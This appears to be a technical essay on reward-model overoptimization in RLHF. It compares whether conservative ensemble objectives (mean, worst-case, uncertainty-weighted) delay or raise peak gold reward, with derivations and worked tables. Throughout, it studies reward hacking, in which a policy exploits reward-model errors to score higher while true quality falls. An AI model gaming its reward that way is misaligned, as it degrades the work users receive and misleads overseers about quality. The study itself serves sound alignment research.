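# Delaying versus reducing overoptimization under conservative reward objectives

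## Reward models, gold rewards and the gold-versus-KL curve

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model, called the policy, is then optimized to score higher under the reward model. This score is a proxy reward because the reward model only approximates people's preferences. True quality rises with the proxy reward at first, then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Researchers call this later stage overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

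Conservative reward objectives, one proposed remedy, replace the single reward model with several and score a response by the lowest reward among them, or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Such an objective might raise the best true quality that a policy reaches, or it might only delay the decline, so that the policy reaches the same peak after more optimization. A delay gives a developer who cannot measure true quality more margin for error, but it does not produce a better model, so it does not help a developer who can measure true quality and stop at the peak. Distinguishing the two effects requires plotting true quality against the amount of optimization, and it is not obvious how to measure either.

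### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The usual recipe rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a number, and only the difference between two numbers determines how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other. Training adjusts the reward r so as to minimize, on average over the comparisons,

loss = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

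where x is the prompt, y⁺ the response that the labeller chose, y⁻ the one that the labeller rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance of either choice, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 3 means 95%. Adding the same constant to every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary and experimenters have to fix it by hand.

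Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied this recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They took a language model, removed the final layer that produces words, and trained it to output a single number. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every pair of responses in a ranking became a training comparison. The human judgments were noisy, with labellers agreeing with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group with about 70% accuracy.

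### Optimizing a policy against the score

Optimization starts from a reference policy, usually a language model already trained on human demonstrations, and moves away from it. KL divergence measures how far the optimized policy has moved, in nats. It is the average of ln(p/q) over responses sampled from the optimized policy, where p is the probability that the optimized policy gives a response and q is the probability that the reference gives it. Identical policies are 0 nats apart, and a policy that kept only the best tenth of the reference's responses would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, away from the reference.

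Many methods put a price on this distance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe a whole range of them as attempts to maximize the same quantity, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence. The coefficient β sets how much reward a nat must bring in to be worth spending. The optimum has a closed form:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

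Suppose the reference policy π₀ assigns equal probability to two responses whose rewards differ by 1. The optimal policy produces the higher-reward response about 2.7 times as often as the other when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. If the reward model overrates a response by δ, that response's weight is multiplied by exp(δ/β), so the optimal policy is very sensitive to reward errors when β is small.

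Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. Raising n applies more optimization and increases computation proportionally.

The distance that best-of-n travels has a simple formula. If no two responses tie, the rank of a random response is uniform between 0 and 1, the top rank u among n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

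KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 12,500 it is 9.43 − 1.00, or about 8.4 nats. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) stopped at n = 12,500, where generating and scoring the responses to 1,000 prompts took roughly 700 A100 GPU-hours.

Researchers long treated the formula as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one good and one bad. Best-of-n can at most return the good one every time, which gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from the reference. The formula, however, grows without limit as n increases. It is accurate when every response is improbable, because the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. That multiplier is 480 at n = 16 and more than 300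 million at n = 12,500. At large n, the KL values on a best-of-n curve are therefore trustworthy for long, varied responses but doubtful for prompts with a few obvious short answers.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy's weights. In RLHF each episode has one step: the policy receives a prompt, writes a response and collects the reward. A separate network, the value function, estimates the expected reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate, and it determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one, computes the product again with the ratio clipped to a narrow interval around 1, and maximizes the smaller of the two. This removes the incentive to push the ratio outside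 the interval in a single update. Schulman and colleagues call the result a pessimistic bound, but the pessimism concerns the size of an update, not doubt about the reward. Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty at every token to limit drift from the starting policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops its value function. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the baseline comes from a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, so only relative standing within the group matters. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the standard version puts the KL term in the loss, and that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than PPO. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a model trained to reason at length, the Chinese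 company DeepSeek used groups of 16 responses and a β of only 0.001. It also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty kept the model close to its original starting point only for the first 400 steps. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training against them may lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits errors in the reward.

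### A gold model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive because every point on a curve needs many new comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with one large reward model, the gold model, and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy models only on response pairs labelled by the gold model. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and used the gold model's scores of the policy's responses only to measure the result.

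Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and a 6-billion-parameter policy was used for comparison. They generated 100,000 comparisons, using 90,000 for training and 10,000 for validation. The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no noise. They shifted each reward model so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to unit variance. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

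One riddle in their data asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and a 12-million-parameter proxy picked the answer from n candidates. At n = 10 it chose "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. At n = 30,000 it chose an answer about a pothole that scored well on both. Scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

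Any study that uses this design measures the gap between proxy and gold rewards, but not the gap between gold rewards and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that the results might not transfer to real settings because reward models correlate substantially with one another.

### The two fitted curves

Plotting gold reward against KL divergence gives the gold-versus-KL curve. For small changes to a policy the divergence grows with the square of the change, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, d, as their measure of distance. For best-of-n the gold reward followed

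R(d) = d (a − b d)

and for reinforcement learning with PPO

R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b are Gao and colleagues' alpha and beta, renamed to avoid confusion with the β of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, a is the slope at the origin and b measures how strongly the curve bends down. The reinforcement-learning form has an infinite slope at the origin, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there. In that form, a is better read as the gold reward at d = 1. When both coefficients are positive, each curve rises to a single maximum and then falls. The peak height is the gold reward at that maximum, and the peak location is the KL divergence there.

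Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6 nats), and it still fitted when they extended n to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning form has weaker support because they chose it after seeing the longer curves.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, so the KL distances at which they peak, such as 8 nats, can't be compared directly. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against proxy reward, though PPO reached a somewhat higher gold peak. Those PPO runs had no KL penalty, because Gao and colleagues had found that a penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

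Larger proxy reward models led to less overoptimization. With the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and b fell as the proxy grew. For PPO, the same value of a fit every proxy size, so the improvement came entirely from a smaller b. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

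More data also helped, though the coefficients showed no clear trend. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same comparisons did not raise the gold reward, but using four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different errors in the proxy. Their interpretation of the fits is that noise lowers a, while failure on responses unlike any in the proxy's training data produces most of b. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, with gold reward and noise both normally distributed around zero. The expected gold reward at a given proxy score is then that score multiplied by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). If the variances are equal, expected gold reward rises half as much as proxy reward. Because it still rises whenever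 proxy reward does, this kind of noise flattens the curve but cannot turn it downward. They attribute the downturn to the unfamiliar responses. For example, a proxy trained only on comparisons that the longer answer won may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

### What later experiments changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the unsettled question of how the amount of data affects gold reward. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for n up to 8,192. This peak grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. That growth is slow, since √(ln M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55 across the whole range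 of data. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse, but plain ln M fitted the smallest proxy about as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues model the gold rewards of different responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A policy at distance d can then gain at most √2·σ·d over the reference. This bound is linear in d, like the start of the best-of-n curve. At any distance, the gain is also at most σ·√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the chance that a given response suits the prompt. This second limit comes from the data and applies to every way of turning the comparisons into a policy. Under these assumptions, conservative scoring with an ensemble trained on the same comparisons can bring a policy closer to the data limit but cannot raise it. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting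 of sampled responses that imitates the KL-penalized optimum, but they did not train a policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their proxies were language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters that picked the better of two stories, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge supplied the labels. The policies learned from the proxies' choices through an online form of direct preference optimization, which trains on ranked pairs instead of numerical rewards. When the policy was trained against a 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasoned before choosing, its gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and had dropped to 501 by step 460. With a proxy of the same size that chose without reasoning first, the rating peaked at 961, even though that proxy matched the gold labels less often on a fixed set of stories. Proxies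 that chose without reasoning first produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimization. The creative-writing results cast doubt on this for the newer kind of proxy, although the two kinds compared differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned. An experimenter has to run the optimization and measure the gold reward to know whether a reward objective raises the peak gold reward.

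An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random seeds. Coste and colleagues use five by default. If one member overrates a response by accident, another will often score it lower. A conservative score takes the lowest score or subtracts a penalty for disagreement, so the policy gains less from a single member's mistake.

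## How to tell a later peak from a higher one

Scoring responses by an ensemble's lowest or discounted reward estimate can change several features of the gold-versus-KL curve. Four measurements are enough to compare two curves: the initial slope, the peak height, the peak location, and the gold reward at the end of a fixed budget, such as a given n or number of training steps. The last is the easiest to report, but it reveals little about the other three.

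The algebra below is a new, unpublished derivation from the two curves Gao and colleagues fitted, and it holds only as far as those fits do. They fitted the curves to single reward models, so applying the same forms to an ensemble's score is an assumption.

### Where each curve peaks

The best-of-n curve, R(d) = d(a − b d), has slope a − 2bd. The slope reaches zero at

d* = a/(2b), where the height is a²/(4b)

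The peak's height also equals a·d*/2, half the initial slope times the distance to the peak. In a caption, Gao and colleagues give a/(2b) as the maximum gold score, but a/(2b) is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

The reinforcement-learning curve, R(d) = d(a − b ln d), has slope a − b − b ln d. Its peak is at

d* = exp(a/b − 1), where the height is b·d*

Here a, the gold reward at d = 1, stands in for the initial slope. Each curve peaks at d* squared nats.

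### Delay and reduction

A pure delay stretches the curve horizontally:

R_new(d) = R(c·d), with c between 0 and 1

The new curve reaches the same gold rewards as the old one, but at distances 1/c times as large, so the peak moves out by a factor of 1/c² in nats. For the best-of-n curve, the stretch turns a into ca and b into c²b. The initial slope therefore falls to c times its old value, but the peak height stays the same, because (ca)²/(4c²b) = a²/(4b). From here on, a conservative objective is said to reduce overoptimization when it raises the peak height.

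Wasted KL divergence can delay the peak without raising it. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. Suppose such changes always account for 36% of a policy's KL divergence and are independent of everything the reward models score. KL divergence adds across independent changes, so the other 64% comes from changes that can affect the rewards. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, those changes cover a distance of √0.64 d = 0.8d. The gold-versus-KL curve becomes R(0.8d), and its peak moves from, say, 6.25 nats to 9.8 nats, while the gold reward at the peak stays the same.

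The same contrast appears within a single training update. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which make bad responses more likely. Their method gives a response less weight when a small change to the reward model would flip the sign of its advantage. Shrinking every advantage by the same factor could only slow the policy down, because the update would keep the same direction. Shrinking mainly the wrong ones changes the direction, so the policy follows a different path, which can have a higher peak.

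In the best-of-n form, a later peak with an unchanged initial slope must also be a higher one, because the height is a·d*/2. A pure delay therefore lowers the initial slope. The same is true of the reinforcement-learning form as long as the peak lies beyond d = 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is 1.79 at 20 nats. Lowering b to 0.32 with a unchanged moves the peak to 70 nats and raises it to 2.68. A pure delay with c = 0.8 also lowers b to 0.32, but it lowers a to 0.87, and the peak stays at 1.79 and moves only to 31 nats. Both changes give the same b, so a smaller b alone is no evidence of a higher peak. In the PPO experiments of Gao and colleagues, one value of a fitted every proxy size while b fell as the proxies grew, so the larger proxies had higher peaks as well as later ones.

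In Gao and colleagues' analysis, repeated data collection also makes the peak both later and higher. If developers retrain the reward model on fresh feedback k times during optimization, a and b stay the same each time, and distances add up across rounds, the gold reward becomes d(a − b ln d + b ln k). The peak then occurs at k times the original distance and is k times as high. Gao and colleagues expect this to fail once the rounds become too short, and they did not test it.

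### A budget that ends too early

Three best-of-n curves show how a limited budget can hide the difference between a later peak and a higher one. The delayed curve is the baseline stretched with c = 0.8. The reduced curve has the same b as the delayed curve and the same initial slope as the baseline.

| | Baseline | Pure delay | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
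| Peak location, as d | 2.5 | 3.125 | 3.91 |
| Peak location, in nats | 6.25 | 9.8 | 15.3 |
| n at the peak | 1,400 | 47,000 | 11.5 million |
| Peak height | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| Gold reward at n = 1,000 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.67 |
| Gold reward at n = 12,500 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.82 |
| Gold reward at n = 60,000 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 1.88 |

At n = 12,500, where Coste and colleagues stopped, d is about 2.90. The baseline has passed its peak, while both altered curves are still rising. An experimenter who stopped there would observe no overoptimization with either altered objective, even though one of them only delays the same peak. Observing no overoptimization therefore doesn't rule out a peak beyond the budget.

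The order of the curves also depends on where the experiment ends. The delayed curve starts below the baseline and crosses above it at d = a/(b(1 + c)), which is about 2.78 here, or n = 6,100. The delay therefore looks harmful if the experiment ends at n = 1,000 and slightly helpful if it ends at n = 12,500. The reduced curve is ahead at every n above 1.

Extending the budget to reach the delayed peak would take about 2,700 A100 GPU-hours at the rate Coste and colleagues used, and reaching the reduced one would take about 640,000. It takes less compute to fit a and b to the part of the curve that the budget covers and calculate the peak from them. The calculated peak is still a prediction, although the best-of-n form did extrapolate well from 6 to 10 nats for single reward models.

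Noise makes the end of the curve harder to read. The usual estimator generates N responses per prompt, sorts them by proxy reward, and averages the gold reward of the top-ranked response in every possible subset of n. The response ranked highest overall is the top one in a fraction n/N of those subsets. When n is far below N, many responses contribute to the average, but at n = N only one response per prompt does. With 1,000 prompts and gold rewards whose standard deviation is 1, the standard error at that last point is about 0.03, as large as the baseline's whole fall from 1.25 to 1.22. Coste and colleagues had this difficulty observing overoptimization within their best-of-n budget, and mislabelled 25% of the training comparisons in their reproduction of the earlier curves to make it visible.

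A cutoff can also distort a study of peak heights. Aouad and colleagues searched for peaks only up to 8.0 nats. According to their theory, the best distance in nats grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If so, proxies trained on the most data are the most likely to peak beyond that limit and have recorded peaks that are too low. In their scaling law, gold reward follows √(min(ln M, K)) for M comparisons and K nats, so it levels off as K grows instead of turning down. A real curve with that shape would have a maximum height but no single peak location, and a delay would mean reaching the plateau later.

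### Other comparisons that mislead

The final score can exaggerate a gain as well as hide one. Suppose the baseline declines faster, with a = 1 and b = 0.3. Its gold reward peaks at 0.83 and falls to 0.37 by n = 12,500. A pure delay with c = 0.6 has the same peak height but still scores 0.83 at n = 12,500. The delay therefore raises the final score by 122% without raising the peak. Coste and colleagues report improvements of up to about 75% for best-of-n, measured on final scores, but a gain of that size can't establish a higher peak without the full reward curve.

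Averaging several single-model curves before looking for the peak creates a similar bias. Two reward models with a = 1 and b of 0.15 and 0.25 have peaks of 1.67 and 1.00, which average 1.33. Their averaged curve has b = 0.2 and peaks at 1.25, because the two models peak at different distances. Coste and colleagues average their single-model curves over the five members of the ensemble, so the peaks of those curves are lower than the average a developer could reach by stopping optimization against each model at its own peak.

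Training steps are a poor substitute for KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues ran PPO without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. With a strong penalty, it levelled off. When results are plotted against steps, an objective that only makes the policy learn more slowly appears to postpone or prevent the decline. Coste and colleagues normally trained for 3,000 steps, but they used 6,000 for their 1.3-billion-parameter reward models because the policy improved more slowly against them. The ensembles' advantage over single models was clearer in the longer runs.

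The KL penalty also confuses the comparison. In their main PPO comparison with noisy labels, Coste and colleagues chose the β that gave each method its best final gold reward. This was 0.1 for mean aggregation and 0.01 for single models, WCO and UWO, so the mean curve differs from the others in its penalty as well as its scoring rule. Using the same β for every rule would also be unfair, because the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, and a rule that halves the spread of the scores has the same effect as doubling β. A better test is to try a range of β values for every rule and compare the highest gold reward each rule reaches. Where the penalty acts only as a form of early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, the best final score across the range also estimates the peak height. They warned that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

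The KL values on the horizontal axis may be wrong. PPO has no formula for its KL divergence, so the obvious substitute is to average ln(p/q) over a sample of responses. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and can be negative. Coste and colleagues avoided negative values by plotting the average of half the square of ln(p/q). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that this average does not in general equal the KL divergence.

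The error can be large. If ln(p/q) for whole responses is normally distributed with mean K, its variance has to be 2K for the probabilities to add up to 1, and half its square averages K + K²/2. A true divergence of 1 nat then appears as 1.5, and one of 10 nats as 60. Coste and colleagues cut off their PPO plots at 150, which would correspond to about 16 nats. Their formula doesn't specify whether the ratio covers a whole response or a single token, and summing over tokens would usually inflate the result much less. The distortion can also differ between objectives. If two policies are both 10 nats from the reference, but the variance of ln(p/q) is 20 for one and 40 for the other, they appear at 60 and 70, and a reader could mistake that gap for a delay.

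A common alternative to the plain average of ln(p/q) adds q/p − 1 to each term. The terms are then never negative and the estimate is still right on average, but Amini and colleagues show that its variance can be unbounded. Their own estimator computes the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position in each sampled response. Its variance is never higher than that of the plain average.

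The choice of estimator also affects training when the estimator serves as the penalty, so the same β can restrain two algorithms differently. According to *SeRL* (2025), GRPO adds the variant with q/p − 1 to its loss, while two related methods, RLOO and Reinforce++, subtract the plain log ratio from the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) finds that the GRPO variant gives biased gradients whether it is added to the loss or subtracted from the reward.

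Best-of-n has a milder version of the problem. Its formula gives every scoring rule the same distance for a given n, but the true divergence also depends on how common the chosen responses are. For a rule that picks responses with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, the estimator proposed by Beirami and colleagues gives about 6.9 nats at n = 12,500, while the formula gives 8.4. If a conservative rule favours common responses, the plot overstates how far it has moved.

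These errors in the horizontal axis do not change the peak's height, which an experimenter reads from the vertical axis. To measure the height, the experimenter only has to continue the run past the peak. Showing that the peak is delayed also requires a trustworthy measure of distance.

### Averaging and pessimism

An ensemble differs from a single reward model in two ways, because it averages out some errors and it may also penalize disagreement. Mean aggregation does only the averaging. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, WCO and UWO from a single formula for a pessimistic reward, in which the mean is the limit with no pessimism. The mean is therefore the right baseline for a conservative rule, and any ensemble gain splits into two parts:

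total gain = (mean − single model) + (WCO or UWO − mean)

Averaging an ensemble's scores can raise the peak even without pessimism. Suppose each member's score is the gold reward plus independent noise with the same variance as the gold reward. The initial slope a is proportional to the correlation between proxy and gold reward, which is 0.71 for one model and 0.91 for the mean of five, so averaging raises a by 29%. If b stays the same, the peak height a²/(4b) rises by 67%. If half the noise variance is shared error, the peak rises by only 25%. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, for bounded rewards, gains in proxy reward carry over better to the gold reward when the two are closer on the base model's responses. It also derives the rate at which averaging brings an ensemble closer to the gold reward.

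Coste and colleagues report win rates that can roughly separate a later peak from a higher one. The win rate is how often the gold model scored an ensemble method's response higher than a single-model policy's response. A method no better than a single model would win 50% of the time. All the runs below used 25% label noise, and UWO used λ = 0.5.

| Method and reward model size | Mean win rate | UWO win rate | Averaging gain, points | Pessimism gain, points |
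|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% | 7.7 | 3.6 |
| Best-of-n, 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| PPO, 7M | 50.8% | 59.0% | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| PPO, 1.3B | 56.2% | 63.1% | 6.2 | 6.9 |

Averaging accounts for most of the best-of-n gain at every size. With PPO, pessimism contributes about half of the gain for the largest reward models and nearly all of it for the smallest. The PPO figures are less certain because their standard deviation across the five single models is over 3 points, compared with about 1 for best-of-n. These win rates come from the end of a fixed budget, so the pessimism gain in the last column could reflect either a higher peak or a delayed decline.

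## How mean, worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring rank responses

Pessimism can improve on averaging only where it ranks or spaces responses differently from the average. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the rewards R₁ to R_k that k reward models give the same response:

mean = (1/k) Σ Rᵢ

WCO = the lowest of R₁, …, R_k

UWO = mean − λ · (1/k) Σ (Rᵢ − mean)²

Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) has one setting to tune, the weight λ on the variance among members, while worst-case optimization (WCO) has none. When λ = 0, UWO is the same as mean aggregation.

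### Five reward models, three responses

Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt.

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Model 2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Model 3 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Model 4 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Model 5 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 4.0 |
| Variance | 0.004 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Mean aggregation | 2.00 | 3.10 | 4.00 |
| WCO | 1.90 | −0.30 | 4.00 |
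| UWO, λ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.81 | 4.00 |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 4.00 |

With only A and B to choose from, mean aggregation picks B and WCO picks A. UWO picks B at λ = 0.1 and A at λ = 0.5, switching at λ = 0.38, where B's extra variance penalty cancels its 1.1 lead in mean score. The better response depends on the gold rewards, which these scores don't determine. A's gold reward is 2, so if B's is −0.3, four models scored B too high and A is better. If B's is 4, the fifth model scored B too low, and choosing A loses 2 units of gold reward.

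Response C has a gold reward of 0, but all five models score it 4.0. Its mean and minimum are both 4.0 and its variance is zero, so every rule picks C at every λ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an ensemble's scores alone cannot reveal an error that all its members share.

UWO's choices also depend on the scale of the rewards, because halving every score halves the mean but quarters the variance. At half scale and λ = 0.5, B gets 1.55 − 0.36 = 1.19 and A gets 1.00, so UWO now picks B. Mean aggregation and WCO pick the same responses at any scale. Values of λ are therefore comparable across experiments only if the rewards are scaled the same way. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, subtracted the standard deviation instead of the variance, which avoids this problem.

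The variance is also symmetric, so UWO penalizes one very high score as much as one very low score. Reflecting B's scores around their mean of 3.1 gives a response D with scores of 2.2, 2.4, 2.1, 2.3 and 6.5. All five models score D above A, and both mean aggregation and WCO pick D. At λ = 0.5, UWO gives D the same 1.65 as B and picks A. Raising one model's score lowers the UWO score once that model is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is 1 unit at λ = 0.5. UWO's penalty here goes beyond discounting an isolated high score, which can be reasonable, because D beats A even without the fifth model.

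### Zero points

WCO and UWO compare the members' scores with one another, so the members need a common zero point, which training on comparisons does not provide. Suppose the fifth model scored every response to this prompt 5 units higher. Its ranking of the responses would not change, and mean aggregation would still pick B over A, because both means would rise by 1. But the lowest score would be 3.8 for B and 1.9 for A, so WCO would switch to B. UWO at λ = 0.5 would also switch, because B's variance would fall to 0.1 and A's would rise to 4.0.

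Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum "meaningless" when members have different zero points. They added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two rewards in each comparison toward a sum of zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) corrects the scores after training. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts each member's average reward for the prompt, calculated on data that the member did not train on. Afrin and Shihab show that putting each model on a common scale across all prompts does not remove offsets specific to one model and one prompt, which inflate the measured disagreement.

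### What the lowest score guarantees

Coste and colleagues argue that WCO prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overestimate the gold reward. If this holds for every response, the lowest member score is a lower bound on the gold reward, so a policy with an average WCO score of 3 must have an average gold reward of at least 3.

The gold reward can still fall toward that bound. Suppose a good response has a gold reward of 4 and the five ensemble members score it 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1, while a mediocre response has a gold reward of 2 and all five members score it 2. A reference policy that produces the two responses equally often has an average WCO score of 1.5 and an average gold reward of 3. Optimizing against WCO leads the policy to produce only the mediocre response, which raises the WCO score to 2 and lowers the gold reward to 2. This is overoptimization even though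 no member overestimates either response, and the gold reward is highest before optimization begins. Mean aggregation ranks the good response higher, scoring it 3.4 and the mediocre one 2.

A pessimistic score also has to be close to the true reward on good responses, as Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, point out. The two conditions together limit the loss. Suppose the score never exceeds the gold reward, and falls short of it by at most ε on the best available response. The response with the highest score then has

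gold reward ≥ its own score ≥ the best response's score ≥ the best gold reward − ε

so choosing it loses at most ε. In the example above, ε is 3 and the loss is 2. Adding members to an ensemble can only lower the minimum. A larger ensemble therefore makes overestimates rarer, but it can also increase ε.

When disagreement is unrelated to quality, WCO does worse than the mean. If each of five members has independent noise with the same variance as the gold reward, their mean has a correlation of 0.91 with the gold reward, as before. If the noise is normally distributed, WCO's correlation is only 0.83, because taking the minimum reduces the noise variance to 45% of a single model's, while averaging reduces it to 20%. Taking the minimum also lowers every score by the same amount on average, which doesn't affect the ranking. If b stays the same, WCO's best-of-n peak is then 17% lower than the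 mean's.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared these rules in 2023 on ensembles of five T5 reward models with up to 3 billion parameters. Taking the minimum did worse overall than the other rules, although it slightly outperformed the mean on Reddit summaries when the reward models were small. The differences between rules were generally small. Hahami and colleagues later cited this work as support for the claim that WCO can underperform the mean when an ensemble is too small or too correlated. But every ensemble in the 2023 study had five members, so the comparison does not test the effect of ensemble size.

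### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules by imagining an adversary who tries to make a response look bad. The ensemble supplies a distribution p of possible rewards for the response, here with probability 1/5 on each member's score. The adversary may replace p with another distribution Q that has a lower average, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

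r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) }

Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities that p and Q put on the score rᵢ. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every qᵢ must equal the same constant, since the probabilities have to add up to 1. This gives

rᵢ + β ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) + β = constant

and therefore

qᵢ = pᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/β)/Z, with Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

This is the formula for the optimal policy with the sign of the reward reversed. Substituting ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) = −rᵢ/β − ln Z into the adversary's total cancels the terms in r and leaves

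r̃ = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For response B at β = 1, the adversary moves about 95% of the probability to the fifth model's score. The expected reward falls from 3.1 to −0.07, and adding the KL penalty of 1.32 gives an effective reward of 1.25. A's effective reward is still almost exactly 2.0, so A ranks above B.

Finance uses the same formula to measure risk. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives it for an adversary who changes how an environment responds to actions rather than the reward. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the policy's KL penalty, but note that the two have different roles and need not be equal.

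When β is very large, the penalty for changing p is too high for any change to be worthwhile, so the effective reward is the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score. With five members, the size of this change is at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, so the penalty disappears as β shrinks and the effective reward becomes the WCO score. At any β in between, the effective reward lies between the lowest score and the mean, and is at most 1.61β above the lowest score.

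UWO comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β:

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when the outlying scores are low. For a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, so the effective reward equals UWO with λ = 1/(2β). For any other distribution, UWO omits the terms after the variance. The table compares the effective reward with UWO for response B.

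| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Effective reward of B | UWO score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2.76 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.34 | −0.53 |
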